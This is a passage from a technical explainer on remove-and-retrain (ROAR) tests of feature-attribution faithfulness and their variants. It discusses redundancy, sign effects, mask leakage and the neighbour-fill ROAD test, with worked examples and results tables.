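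For models that select features explicitly, for example through a penalty that sets some weights to zero, Hooker and colleagues recommend masking the ignored inputs before retraining. In the example, this means blanking B, C and D from the start, so that removing A leaves the retrained model nothing to learn from. This requires knowing which inputs the original model ignores, which is easy to tell from a linear model's weights but not from a deep network's.

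They argue that ROAR remains valid for linear models and deep networks because every feature can contribute to their predictions. This is a good argument when the features are exact copies. When gradient descent trains a linear model or a fully connected network, it makes identical updates to the weights on two identical inputs. If the initial weights are small, the trained model relies on both inputs about equally. A faithful map then ranks A and D together and scores well on ROAR.

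The argument is weaker if one copy is fainter. Suppose D is always one tenth of A. In a linear model that starts from zero weights, D's updates are a tenth as large as A's, so its weight is too, and its contribution (weight times value) is a hundredth of A's. D may even rank below B and C, which can pick up small weights from chance patterns in the training data. Yet a model retrained without A can learn a larger weight for D. A network that can use every feature may therefore still rely more on some features than on others that are equally informative.

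### Recomputing the attributions

Hooker and colleagues say that recomputing the attributions after each retraining would make ROAR valid for decision stumps. They did not do this in their own experiments, which were already very large, and considered it unnecessary for deep networks. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), by Madsen and colleagues, applies the idea to text models under the name Recursive ROAR:

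1. Train a model and compute the importance of every token in every text.
2. Mask a small share of the tokens, taking the most important ones first.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Use the new model to recompute the importance of the remaining tokens, then return to step 2.

In the four-feature example, the first round removes A. The second model has to use D, so a faithful method ranks D first, and the second round removes it. Accuracy falls to 50% with half the features gone. A method that keeps choosing B and C does not cause this drop, so the test can now distinguish the two methods.

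The paper summarises each curve in one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let $r(t)$ be the performance after masking a fraction $t$ of the tokens at random, $m(t)$ the performance after masking the tokens a method ranks highest, and $b$ the performance with everything masked. Then

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \left(r(t) - m(t)\right)dt}{\int_0^1 \left(r(t) - b\right)dt}$$

A method that does no better than random scores 0, and one that destroys all performance immediately scores 1. If we join the example's points with straight lines, ordinary ROAR with the order A, B, C, D scores −0.24, and Recursive ROAR with a faithful method scores 0.47. No method can reach 1 in this example, because removing any one feature leaves a copy of the class information.

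The experiments tested four importance measures: attention weights, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. The tests used eight datasets and two types of model, an older recurrent network with attention and the transformer RoBERTa. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about short stories and detecting diagnoses in hospital notes. The main finding was that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model. There was no general ranking of the measures, and Integrated Gradients was rarely worth the extra computation. A method's ROAR results on photographs are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on text.

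Recursive ROAR needs new attributions at every step, and the steps for one method cannot run in parallel because each depends on the one before. It also moves further from the original model, since only the first batch of removed tokens is chosen from that model's explanations and later batches are chosen from explanations of the retrained models that replace it. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* therefore acknowledges that the test evaluates a type of model rather than one trained instance. A later paper by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, objects that existing ways of dealing with unfamiliar masked inputs require a lot of computation and rely on proxy models.

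### Comparing the top features with the bottom ones

DiffROAR, which Shah and colleagues built to test the assumption that larger gradients mark more relevant pixels, keeps ordinary retraining but changes the comparison. They rank pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, and define the predictive power of a set of pixels as the best accuracy that a given architecture can achieve from those pixels alone, and estimate it by retraining. The score at level $k$ is

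$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{PredPower}(\text{top } k) - \text{PredPower}(\text{bottom } k)$$

where "top $k$" means keeping only the fraction $k$ of pixels that the method ranks highest in each image. A positive score means that the highest-ranked pixels are more useful than the lowest-ranked ones. A random ranking scores zero on average.

The first term is a keep-and-retrain result and the second is a ROAR result, so the scores can be calculated from the tables that Hooker and colleagues published. With 10% of ImageNet pixels kept, the plain gradient scores 67.63 − 66.75 = 0.9 points, Integrated Gradients 2.2 and SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients 52.2. By this measure the gradient is barely informative, whereas in ROAR it looks worse than random. However, the gradient ranking in those tables keeps the sign, so it can put useful pixels with negative scores near the bottom, and it differs slightly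 from the ranking that Shah and colleagues tested.

Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each model and level. For ordinary networks, the results were mixed:

| Collection | Network | DiffROAR for the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two-hidden-layer network | Positive at every level below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two-hidden-layer network | About the same as random at most levels |
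| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative when less than about 40% of pixels are kept |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative when less than about 40% of pixels are kept |

In the last two cases, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for recognising the class than those with the largest.

They then tried adversarially trained networks, which learn from images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. The gradients of these networks scored well on all four collections, and training against larger changes raised the scores further. On SVHN with 10% of the pixels kept, the adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary ones. The same held for three other architectures. With 20% of pixels kept, ordinary training gave about −5, 2 and 1 points, while adversarial training gave about 15.

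In a check on CIFAR-10, replacing values with random noise gave the same results as replacing them with zeros. Skipping retraining did change some results. The ordinary two-hidden-layer networks then seemed to satisfy the assumption as well as the adversarially trained ones did, although the ResNet results kept their overall pattern.

In the four-feature example, DiffROAR distinguishes the faithful order from the useless one, which ROAR cannot do. At a level of 25%, the top feature in the useless order B, C, A, D gives 50% accuracy and the bottom one gives 100%, so the score is −50 points. In the faithful order A, B, C, D, both give 100%, so the score is zero, the same as for a random ranking. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme version of this limitation, a dataset in which all the features are positive in one class and negative in the other. Any feature can then replace any other, so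 no ranking can do better than the rest.

They also state that DiffROAR, like ROAR, assumes the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. In support, they cite studies in which networks of the same design learned similar features in separate training runs. But those studies varied the training run, whereas ROAR also removes features that the first network may have relied on. A reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper suggested training two identical networks from different random seeds and comparing their importance maps. This would at least show how much the maps differ before any pixels are removed.

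### A test with known informative regions

Because of this assumption, Shah and colleagues also tested gradients without retraining, on images where they knew which region was informative. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that appears in both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

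Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the line pattern left their predictions unchanged on almost every image, so the predictions depended on the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern. Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and occlusion behaved the same way, marking both blocks when the digit's position varied and only the digit when it was fixed.

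The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler dataset, where each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. Adding up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and the gradient of that sum is 1 for each of the five, whichever one is nonzero. A network with a hidden layer could in principle have a gradient that singles out the right number, but the ordinary networks trained in the paper gave all five equal weight. The paper also proves that, for a slightly noisier version of this data, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has an optimal solution that weights the five equally, where "optimal" means separating the classes by the widest possible margin.

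The gradient is correct in these cases, since a small change in an empty position would alter the output. The mistake is reading it as a map of the evidence in the present image. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about BlockMNIST, where a user could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relies on the line pattern.

Leakage of this simple kind cannot fully explain the negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. If a ranking by gradient breaks ties at random in the ten-number dataset, its top number holds the evidence one time in five, which allows 60% accuracy, while its bottom number never holds the evidence, which allows only 50%. The DiffROAR score is then 10 points, which is weak but still positive. In the image datasets, something else must make the pixels with the largest gradients less useful than those with the smallest.

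### What retrained accuracy depends on

BlockMNIST supports the DiffROAR results because it examines the original networks directly, which ROAR alone cannot do. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* points out that the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on the mutual information between the altered data and the class. In the four-feature example, the mutual information stays at one bit until both A and D are removed, then falls to zero. The original model affects the result only by helping to determine which features ROAR removes.

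Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) similarly describe ROAR in *GANMEX* as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. They compared ten combinations of an attribution method and a reference image on handwritten digits, using two tests. One test altered the 100 highest-ranked pixels and measured the effect on the original network, and the other was a version of ROAR. Integrated Gradients with their own reference image came first in the test on the original network but sixth in ROAR. DeepLIFT with the most similar training image from the other class as its reference came eighth on the original network and fourth in ROAR. Retraining may not be the only reason the rankings differ, because the ROAR networks also had the easier task of telling apart two digits instead of ten.

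Sarpong and Commey nevertheless count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift. That control is a good reason to trust ROAR's measurement of what a ranking removes from a dataset, but a weaker reason to treat the score as a measure of faithfulness to one model, since the retrained model can compensate in ways the original could not. Fine-tuning the original network instead of retraining from random weights might keep the two models closer, but the fine-tuned network could still learn to use D.

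ROAR therefore measures how much usable information about the class a dataset loses when its top-ranked features are removed. This is the right measure for deciding which features a future model could do without. Finding out whether a deployed model relies on decoy pixels in the corners requires testing that model, because a retrained one may have learned to use the digits instead.

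## Does ROAR underrate methods that give negative scores?

A signed attribution map ranks pixels from the strongest evidence for a class to the strongest evidence against it. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels first, so the strongly negative ones go last and may make up most of what is left for retraining. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2025; AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that these pixels often reveal the class, which keeps retrained accuracy high and gives a good map a bad score. They call this the sign issue.

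Their pictures of handwritten digits show how this happens. When they removed 90% of the pixels from a 7, in the order given by Integrated Gradients, the remaining strokes formed a 1, and those left from a 9 formed a 4. These strokes counted against the true class because they also fit another digit. In an image of a real 1, the same strokes should score positively, so ROAR removes them. A new network can then learn to classify a shape like a 1 as a 7.

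### A feature shared by two classes

Suppose 100 images are split equally among four classes, and one feature appears in 40 of them, 16 from class $y$ and 24 from class $y^*$. An image with the feature is more likely to be $y^*$, so a network may count the feature for $y^*$ and against $y$. ROAR then removes the feature from the $y^*$ images but leaves it in the $y$ images.

| | Images of $y$ | All other images |
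|---|---|---|
| Feature visible, before removal | 16 | 24 |
| Feature not visible, before removal | 9 | 51 |
| Feature visible, after removal | 16 | 0 |
| Feature not visible, after removal | 9 | 75 |

The chance that an image with the feature belongs to $y$ rises from 0.4 to 1. The uncertainty about whether an image belongs to $y$ is 0.811 bits at the start, so the mutual information between the feature and $y$ is

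$$\text{before: } 0.811 - (0.4 \times 0.971 + 0.6 \times 0.610) = 0.06 \text{ bits}$$

$$\text{after: } 0.811 - 0.84 \times 0.491 = 0.40 \text{ bits}$$

This can happen because the removal depends on the class. Each map explains the class that the first network predicts, so ROAR removes the same feature from images of one class and leaves it in images of another. Madsen and colleagues likewise object that retraining leaks the correct label.

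These figures are for the yes-or-no question of whether an image belongs to $y$, while ROAR measures accuracy over all the classes. For the four-way label, the information in the feature falls from 0.67 to 0.40 bits, and the best accuracy possible from the feature alone falls from 49% to 41%. The images have therefore not become more informative overall. But if ROAR had removed the feature from both classes, the feature would carry no information and the best accuracy would be 25%. The method found that the feature mattered in both classes, but its ROAR score reflects only part of that finding.

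### The general theorem

Cai and colleagues call a set of features secondary evidence for $y$ if it carries information about $y$, but less than the primary evidence does, and carries more information about some other class. Their theorem states that removing the highest scores first always increases the information that secondary evidence carries about $y$. The proof assumes that:

- all classes are equally common;
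- only two classes share the feature;
- the feature appears in a larger share of images than any one class makes up;
- ROAR removes the feature from every $y^*$ image and from no $y$ image;
- a removed feature looks the same as one that was never there.

For a feature shared by more than two classes, they divide the classes into two groups by the sign of the feature's attribution and apply the same argument. They treat the third assumption as following from the feature being shared, but two classes can also share a rare feature.

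The proof also approximates the change in $x \log x$ over a step of size $\delta$ as $\delta$ times the slope at the start of the step. Here $\delta$ is the share of all images that belong to $y^*$ and contain the feature. The approximation is accurate only for small steps. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.24, and the approximation gives an increase of 0.47 bits, when the true increase is 0.34.

The approximation can even get the direction of the change wrong. Suppose the feature appears in all 25 images of $y^*$ but only 2 of the 25 images of $y$. The assumptions still hold, yet the information about $y$ falls from 0.052 to 0.041 bits. Before removal, the feature was useful mainly as a sign that an image was not $y$, and after ROAR removes it, it can no longer be used that way.

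The theorem holds without approximation if images with the feature are more likely to belong to $y$ than images without it, as in the first example, where the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.15. The sign issue is therefore real for features typical of both classes, but the theorem as stated is too general.

### Negative scores on the right object

Cai and colleagues show that a correct map can contain negative scores on the object itself, even though these can look like errors. This can happen when the map explains the class probability, because softmax makes the classes compete.

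The classifier from the first section has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, which give a cat probability of 67%. If adding a feature such as fur raises the cat logit by 0.5 and the dog logit by 1, the cat probability falls to 59%. The fur therefore gets a negative attribution for "cat" although it raised the cat logit.

In general, let $\xi_k$ be the amount by which a feature raises the logit of class $k$, and $f_k$ the probability of class $k$ without the feature. The feature raises the logit of $y$ but lowers its probability when

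$$1 < e^{\xi_y} < \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{f_k}{1 - f_y}\, e^{\xi_k}$$

The right-hand side is an average over the other classes, weighted by how likely each one is. For the fur, this average is 2.26, which is greater than $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so the condition holds.

In their experiments, Cai and colleagues define attributions in terms of the probability, so this effect can occur. It cannot explain the 2019 results, because Hooker and colleagues computed attributions for logits. A logit map can still contain negative scores for shared features if the network has learned to lower the class's logit when they are present.

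In a plain gradient map, a negative value means that the class score would rise if the pixel were darker, not that the pixel is evidence against the class. If the pixel is already darker than the replacement value, its darkness may be raising the score. For example, a pixel with a gradient of −2 that is 3 units below the replacement value contributes about +6. A signed ranking still puts this pixel near the bottom, so ROAR leaves it in the image.

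### Results with 90% of the pixels removed

Cai and colleagues ran ROAR and keep-and-retrain (KAR), which they call KEAR, on three image collections. They trained a small convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and an EfficientNet on STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. The table gives the retrained accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. In the table, ROAR leaves only the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels, so lower accuracy is better. KAR leaves only the highest-ranked 10%, so higher accuracy is better.

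| Ranking | MNIST: ROAR | MNIST: KAR | CIFAR-10: ROAR | CIFAR-10: KAR | STL-10: ROAR | STL-10: KAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.62 | 78.62 | 63.34 | 63.34 | 60.19 | 60.19 |
| Gradient | 88.93 | 94.38 | 74.05 | 72.58 | 62.16 | 60.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.30 | 97.34 | 84.16 | 83.45 | 65.85 | 62.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.02 | 98.99 | 79.54 | 83.86 | 60.66 | 71.99 |

On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients appears to fail under ROAR, with 79.54% accuracy against 63.34% for random removal, but to succeed under KAR, with 83.86% against the same 63.34%. These results are compatible because the top tenth and the bottom tenth of its ranking are both far more informative than a random tenth. The sign issue would produce this pattern, since strong positive and strong negative scores lie at opposite ends of the ranking, with unimportant pixels between them. It would also explain the similar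 pattern that Hooker and colleagues found on Birdsnap. However, both accuracies would also be high if the positions of the remaining pixels revealed the class.

Integrated Gradients has the highest KAR score on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, it leads SmoothGrad by only 0.41 points, and the standard deviations are 1.10 and 0.59, so the two are effectively tied there.

Cai and colleagues suggest reading the two tests together. The highest-ranked pixels should give higher accuracy than the lowest-ranked ones, and if they don't, the method may have assigned the signs wrongly. The difference between the two accuracies is the DiffROAR score of Shah and colleagues, here applied to signed rankings:

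| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5.5 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 8.0 | −0.7 | −3.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.0 | 4.3 | 11.3 |

Only Integrated Gradients has a positive score on all three datasets, but its score on MNIST is the lowest. The tenth of pixels it ranks lowest on MNIST is enough for 97% accuracy, so the top tenth can't do much better.

### Judging a test by its winner

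Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to come first, SmoothGrad second and the plain gradient third, because Integrated Gradients compares the image with an explicit reference and SmoothGrad reduces noise in the gradient. They then treat the fact that Integrated Gradients came first under KAR but not under ROAR as evidence for KAR and against ROAR. This is partly circular, because researchers need such tests to find out which method is best.

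The design also gives Integrated Gradients an advantage. The method's reference image supplies the replacement values, so it gives a score of zero to every pixel that removal would leave unchanged, and its highest-ranked pixels tend to differ from their replacement values. On MNIST, where most of each image is black, that alone could favour the strokes of the digit if the replacement value is also black. The study's only control is the random ranking. Ranking pixels by their distance from the replacement value, which needs no network, would show how much of the KAR result comes from this advantage.

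One of the new tests did contradict the expectation. In a fine-tuning version on ImageNet, Cai and colleagues found Integrated Gradients nearly indistinguishable from a random baseline on a Swin transformer. They attribute this failure to Integrated Gradients itself, although they attribute the method's poor ROAR results to ROAR.

### Does the sign explain the 2019 ranking?

In the 2019 study, ROAR removed pixels by signed score for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and ordinary SmoothGrad. For the two successful methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, it in effect removed pixels by magnitude. Cai and colleagues point out that the comparison mixed these two kinds of ranking.

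The sign explains only a small part of the gap. In the 2018 version, squaring a single gradient map, which discards the sign, gained about 5 points, compared with 57 for squaring and averaging together. Neither version tested an ordinary SmoothGrad average ranked by absolute value, which would help to separate the causes.

Results on CIFAR-10 are also evidence against the sign being the main explanation. Shah and colleagues ignored the sign when they ranked pixels, yet ordinary ResNets still had negative DiffROAR scores when few pixels remained. They report that their findings also hold for gradients of the training loss, so the choice of the logit is not the cause. When Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by magnitude in a fine-tuning test, none of their three methods beat random removal on CIFAR-10.

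Ranking features by the magnitude of their scores, which Cai and colleagues call |ROAR|, is still the most direct fix for the sign issue. According to a figure caption in their paper, |ROAR| for Integrated Gradients is six points below random removal, but their result tables include this ranking only with fine-tuning. They note that |ROAR| cannot correct for redundant features.

It also cannot recover a feature whose effects cancel out. Cai and colleagues give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, evaluated at (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the reference. The function is zero all along the line between these points, so Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero. Yet changing either feature alone to 0 would raise the output to 1.

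### Does keep-and-retrain separate the methods?

For a signed map, KAR and ROAR test different evidence, although Sarpong and Commey describe KAR as the dual of ROAR. Keeping 10% of the pixels in KAR leaves those with the most positive scores, while removing 90% in ROAR leaves those with the most negative scores.

Hooker and colleagues called KAR "a poor discriminator between estimators" because it separated the methods' accuracies much less than ROAR did. Cai and colleagues reply that the wide spread under ROAR came from comparing signed with unsigned maps. To check this against the 2019 results, the next table gives the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest accuracy in each group when only 10% of the pixels remained.

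| Maps compared | Birdsnap: ROAR | Birdsnap: KAR | Food-101: ROAR | Food-101: KAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 methods | 59.8 | 17.6 | 74.8 | 16.2 |
| Six signed | 17.3 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 11.9 |
| Six unsigned | 11.2 | 8.1 | 19.5 | 7.2 |

The signed group contains the three base methods and their SmoothGrad versions, and the unsigned group contains the SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions. Most of ROAR's apparent advantage disappears within each group, which supports Cai and colleagues. ROAR still has the wider spread in all four comparisons, but it is more than twice as wide only for the unsigned maps on Food-101.

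In the new experiments, KAR separated the three methods by 4.6 points on MNIST, 11.3 on CIFAR-10 and 11.6 on STL-10, compared with 8.1, 10.1 and 5.2 for ROAR. A test can also separate methods by a property unrelated to faithfulness, such as how often their top pixels differ from the fill, so a wide spread alone doesn't show that a test is valid.

### Matching the ranking to the measurement

One problem is that ROAR orders pixels by the direction of their effect but measures accuracy, which depends on evidence for and against every class. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) tests direction and accuracy separately, for models built from decision trees. Some tests remove the most positive features and check that the model's output falls, while others remove the most negative features and check that it rises. A third group ranks features by absolute value and measures accuracy, because removing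 features by magnitude isn't meant to push the output in either direction. Each test also has a version that keeps the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and there are three ways to fill in missing features. This gives 18 tests, none of which retrains the model.

When the model stays fixed, keeping the sign can help. Madsen and colleagues trained a language model on partly masked text so that they could later mask words without retraining it. On a sentiment task, Integrated Gradients had a relative area between curves (RACU) of 1.06 with signs and 0.45 with absolute values. Masking the words that supported the prediction left those that opposed it, which could push the model towards the opposite label and raise the score above 1, otherwise the maximum. A retrained model could instead learn what the remaining words indicate. For the gradient multiplied by the input, however, keeping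 the sign lowered the score from 0.24 to −0.12.

Madsen and colleagues add that papers often omit whether they ranked pixels by signed or absolute scores, so a reader may have to check the code. This makes ROAR figures hard to compare across papers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% when the 50% of pixels ranked highest by its method were removed. Cai and colleagues report 79.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the 90% ranked highest by Integrated Gradients removed. The attribution method may account for much of that difference, but so may the network, the training or the treatment of negative scores.

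The sign issue could also affect RISE, even though its scores are never negative. Regions that lower the class probability rank last, so ROAR would remove them last. Taking absolute values would not change this order, so ranking by magnitude would require the debiased version of RISE.

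## Can the shape of the removed region give the answer away?

Suppose a network is trained to detect whether an object is in the left or right half of a photograph. A good attribution method ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR replaces them with the channel mean. This leaves a flat patch on the side where the object was. A new network can learn to detect the patch, so retrained accuracy stays near 100% and the good method gets the worst possible score.

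Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) use this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to explain mask leakage, in which the shape and position of the removed region carry information about the class. They also describe a worthless method that gets a perfect score on the reverse test, keep-and-retrain (KAR). It marks the top of the image for one class and the bottom for the other, whatever the image shows, so a new network can predict the class from the position of the remaining pixels.

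Mask leakage raises the retrained model's accuracy in both tests, which counts against a method in ROAR and in its favour in KAR. Leakage could therefore explain why SmoothGrad scores poorly in ROAR and well in KAR on Birdsnap, but the sign issue could also explain this.

### Separating the mask from the pixels

Let $Y$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the test removed, and $X'$ the image after filling. There are two ways to add up the information that $M$ and $X'$ together carry about the class, one starting with the mask and the other with the image:

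$$I(Y;M) + I(Y;X' \mid M) = I(Y;X') + I(Y;M \mid X')$$

Rearranging this gives the decomposition of Rong and colleagues:

$$\underbrace{I(Y;X')}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(Y;X' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(Y;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(Y;M \mid X')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The outcome is all the information about the class that a retrained network could learn from the modified image. Rong and colleagues use it as a stand-in for retrained accuracy. For example, with two equally common classes and 0.5 bits of information, the best achievable accuracy is between 75% and 89%.

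Feature information is what the pixel values add if one already knows the mask, and Rong and colleagues want the test to measure this. Mask information is what the mask reveals by itself. The mitigator is what the mask would still add after seeing the modified image, so it measures how much of the mask's information the fill has hidden.

In the left-or-right example, the mask information is one bit and the feature information is zero, because only background remains. The flat patch makes the mask obvious, so the mitigator is zero and the outcome is one bit. If the fill blended seamlessly into the background, the modified image would contain no information about the side. The mitigator would then be one bit and the outcome zero, which is the right result for a method that found the object.

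A constant fill makes the mitigator vanish in nearly every photograph. Few original pixels have exactly the fill colour, so one can recover the mask by marking every pixel of that colour, and being told the mask adds no information. A black fill on handwritten digits is an exception, because removing part of the black background leaves it unchanged.

No fill can completely separate the two sources. If each photograph in the example also had a caption naming the side, and the removal left the caption intact, a model could classify every image correctly from the caption alone. Yet the feature information would be zero by definition, because the mask already determines the class. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that the mask and the modified image must share some information if both depend on the class, so they aim to minimize it.

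### Classifying images from the masks alone

Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. The masks came from eight methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. With masks from SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on full images and 10% for guessing.

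A small network with three convolutional layers learned to recover the mask from a filled image by labeling each pixel as original or filled. With a constant fill, it made almost no mistakes. Both conditions for mask leakage therefore hold, since the masks carry a lot of class information and the constant fill does not hide them.

A mask can carry a lot of information about the class because the attribution method computes it from the whole image, including the pixels that the test then removes. The mask can therefore encode the first network's prediction. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that if a method computes its map from the image alone, the features it selects cannot carry more information about the label than the full image does. A method that also receives the correct label can exceed this limit. Hooker and colleagues explained the class that the network predicted, which depends only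 on the image once the network is trained, so the limit applies to their modified images. Those images could still contain much more class information than the remaining pixel values alone.

The 80% figure measures what a retrained network could learn from the masks, not how much of its accuracy came from them. The remaining pixels may contain the same information, in which case either source would be enough.

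A mask can also help a network predict the class even when the mask alone reveals nothing about it. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example with three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label matches $a$ 90% of the time, and otherwise it matches $b$ 90% of the time. The explanation selects $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but never selects $c$.

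The value of $a$ alone allows 70% accuracy, since $a$ is 90% reliable half the time and useless the other half. A network trained on the selected feature reaches 90%, because the feature's position reveals $c$. A network trained on the masks alone would stay at 50%, because $c$ by itself is unrelated to the label. In the decomposition above, the benefit appears as feature information, so a test with masks alone would miss it.

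Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives this explanation its best possible score, because nothing that remains after removal helps predict the label. Yet the explanation omits $c$, which determines which of the other two features matters. They propose measuring this problem by the mutual information between the label and the fact that the explanation selected those features, given the features' values. This is zero only if the selection adds no information about the label beyond those values.

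### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues wanted a fill that makes the mask hard to detect, runs quickly on a whole dataset and has few settings to tune. Their solution, Noisy Linear Imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\text{sum of the four direct neighbours}\right) + \tfrac{1}{12}\left(\text{sum of the four diagonal neighbours}\right)$$

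The weights add up to one. A direct neighbour gets twice the weight of a diagonal one because it is one step away on the pixel grid instead of two. On CIFAR-10, a pixel's correlation is 0.89 with a direct neighbour and 0.82 with a diagonal one, so both predict its value well.

Suppose one pixel is missing and its direct neighbours have values of 0.50, 0.54, 0.62 and 0.50, which add up to 2.16. The diagonal neighbours are 0.48, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.54, for a total of 2.28. The estimate is

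$$\frac{2.16}{6} + \frac{2.28}{12} = 0.36 + 0.19 = 0.55$$

The method then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the final value might be 0.58. Without noise, a retrained network could learn to detect filled pixels by checking whether each one exactly equals the weighted average of its neighbours.

If two neighbouring pixels are missing, each estimate depends on the other. Let $p$ and $q$ be direct neighbours, and suppose the known pixels contribute 0.45 to $p$ and 0.50 to $q$. Then

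$$p = 0.45 + \frac{q}{6}, \qquad q = 0.50 + \frac{p}{6}$$

and solving the two equations together gives $p \approx 0.549$ and $q \approx 0.591$. Removing half of a 224 by 224 image produces about 25,000 such equations per colour channel. Each contains at most nine unknowns, so the system is sparse, meaning that almost all its coefficients are zero, and standard software solves it quickly.

The small network that had detected constant fills almost perfectly made many more mistakes with the neighbour-based fill. It made even more when Rong and colleagues filled the gaps with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic image content. But the GAN sometimes added features that weren't in the original image, such as new markings on a dog, and produced artefacts when most of the image was missing. It also needed separate training and tuning, so Rong and colleagues recommend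 the neighbour-based fill.

The new fill can change which method ranks higher. When Rong and colleagues replaced the top-ranked half of the pixels with a constant fill and retrained, accuracy was 74.95% for SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients and 73.37% for SmoothGrad on Guided Backprop. Lower accuracy is better here, so Guided Backprop ranked higher. The neighbour-based fill reversed the order, with accuracies of 67.52% and 70.47% respectively. Mask leakage had apparently worsened the Integrated Gradients result more.

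### From ROAR to ROAD

Rong and colleagues then compared how different versions of the test rank the eight methods. They used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. The table also includes their results for Food-101, for which they trained over 1,000 networks.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10: constant fill | CIFAR-10: neighbour fill | Food-101: constant fill | Food-101: neighbour fill |
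|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most vs least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With vs without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With vs without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, the neighbour-based fill made the rankings from the two orders of removal agree much more closely. With a constant fill, for example, SmoothGrad ranked worst of the four versions of Integrated Gradients when the most important pixels were removed first, but best when the least important were removed first. With the neighbour-based fill, it ranked best in both orders.

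Retraining also made little difference to the rankings once the gaps were filled from neighbouring pixels, so Rong and colleagues dropped retraining. Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), removes pixels in order of importance, fills the gaps from their neighbours and measures the accuracy of the original network. On one graphics card, evaluating Integrated Gradients took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD.

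Because ROAD skips retraining, it also prevents a new network from making up for a removed feature by using a duplicate. In the earlier four-feature example, removing A would lower accuracy in ROAD because the original model ignores A's duplicate, D.

But the two tests can give similar rankings and still measure different losses of accuracy. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) after removing the pixels that SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients ranked highest.

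| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fill, retrained (ROAR) | 74.94 | 74.95 | 65.18 |
| Constant fill, not retrained | 44.06 | 14.67 | 10.90 |
| Neighbour fill, retrained | 69.72 | 67.52 | 60.37 |
| Neighbour fill, not retrained (ROAD) | 67.66 | 45.63 | 24.55 |

With 10% of the pixels removed, the neighbour-based fill reduces the effect of skipping retraining from 31 points to 2. With 90% removed, the effect is still 36 points. Distribution shift therefore still badly affects the original network when most pixels are removed, so a low ROAD accuracy there doesn't show that the evidence is gone.

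ROAD takes less compute than ROAR, but its results don't simply reproduce ROAR's. They closely match those of a retrained test that uses the new fill. With the most important pixels removed first, ROAD's rank correlation with ROAR itself was 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on Food-101. If the constant fill distorts ROAR, some disagreement is desirable.

### Agreement is not correctness

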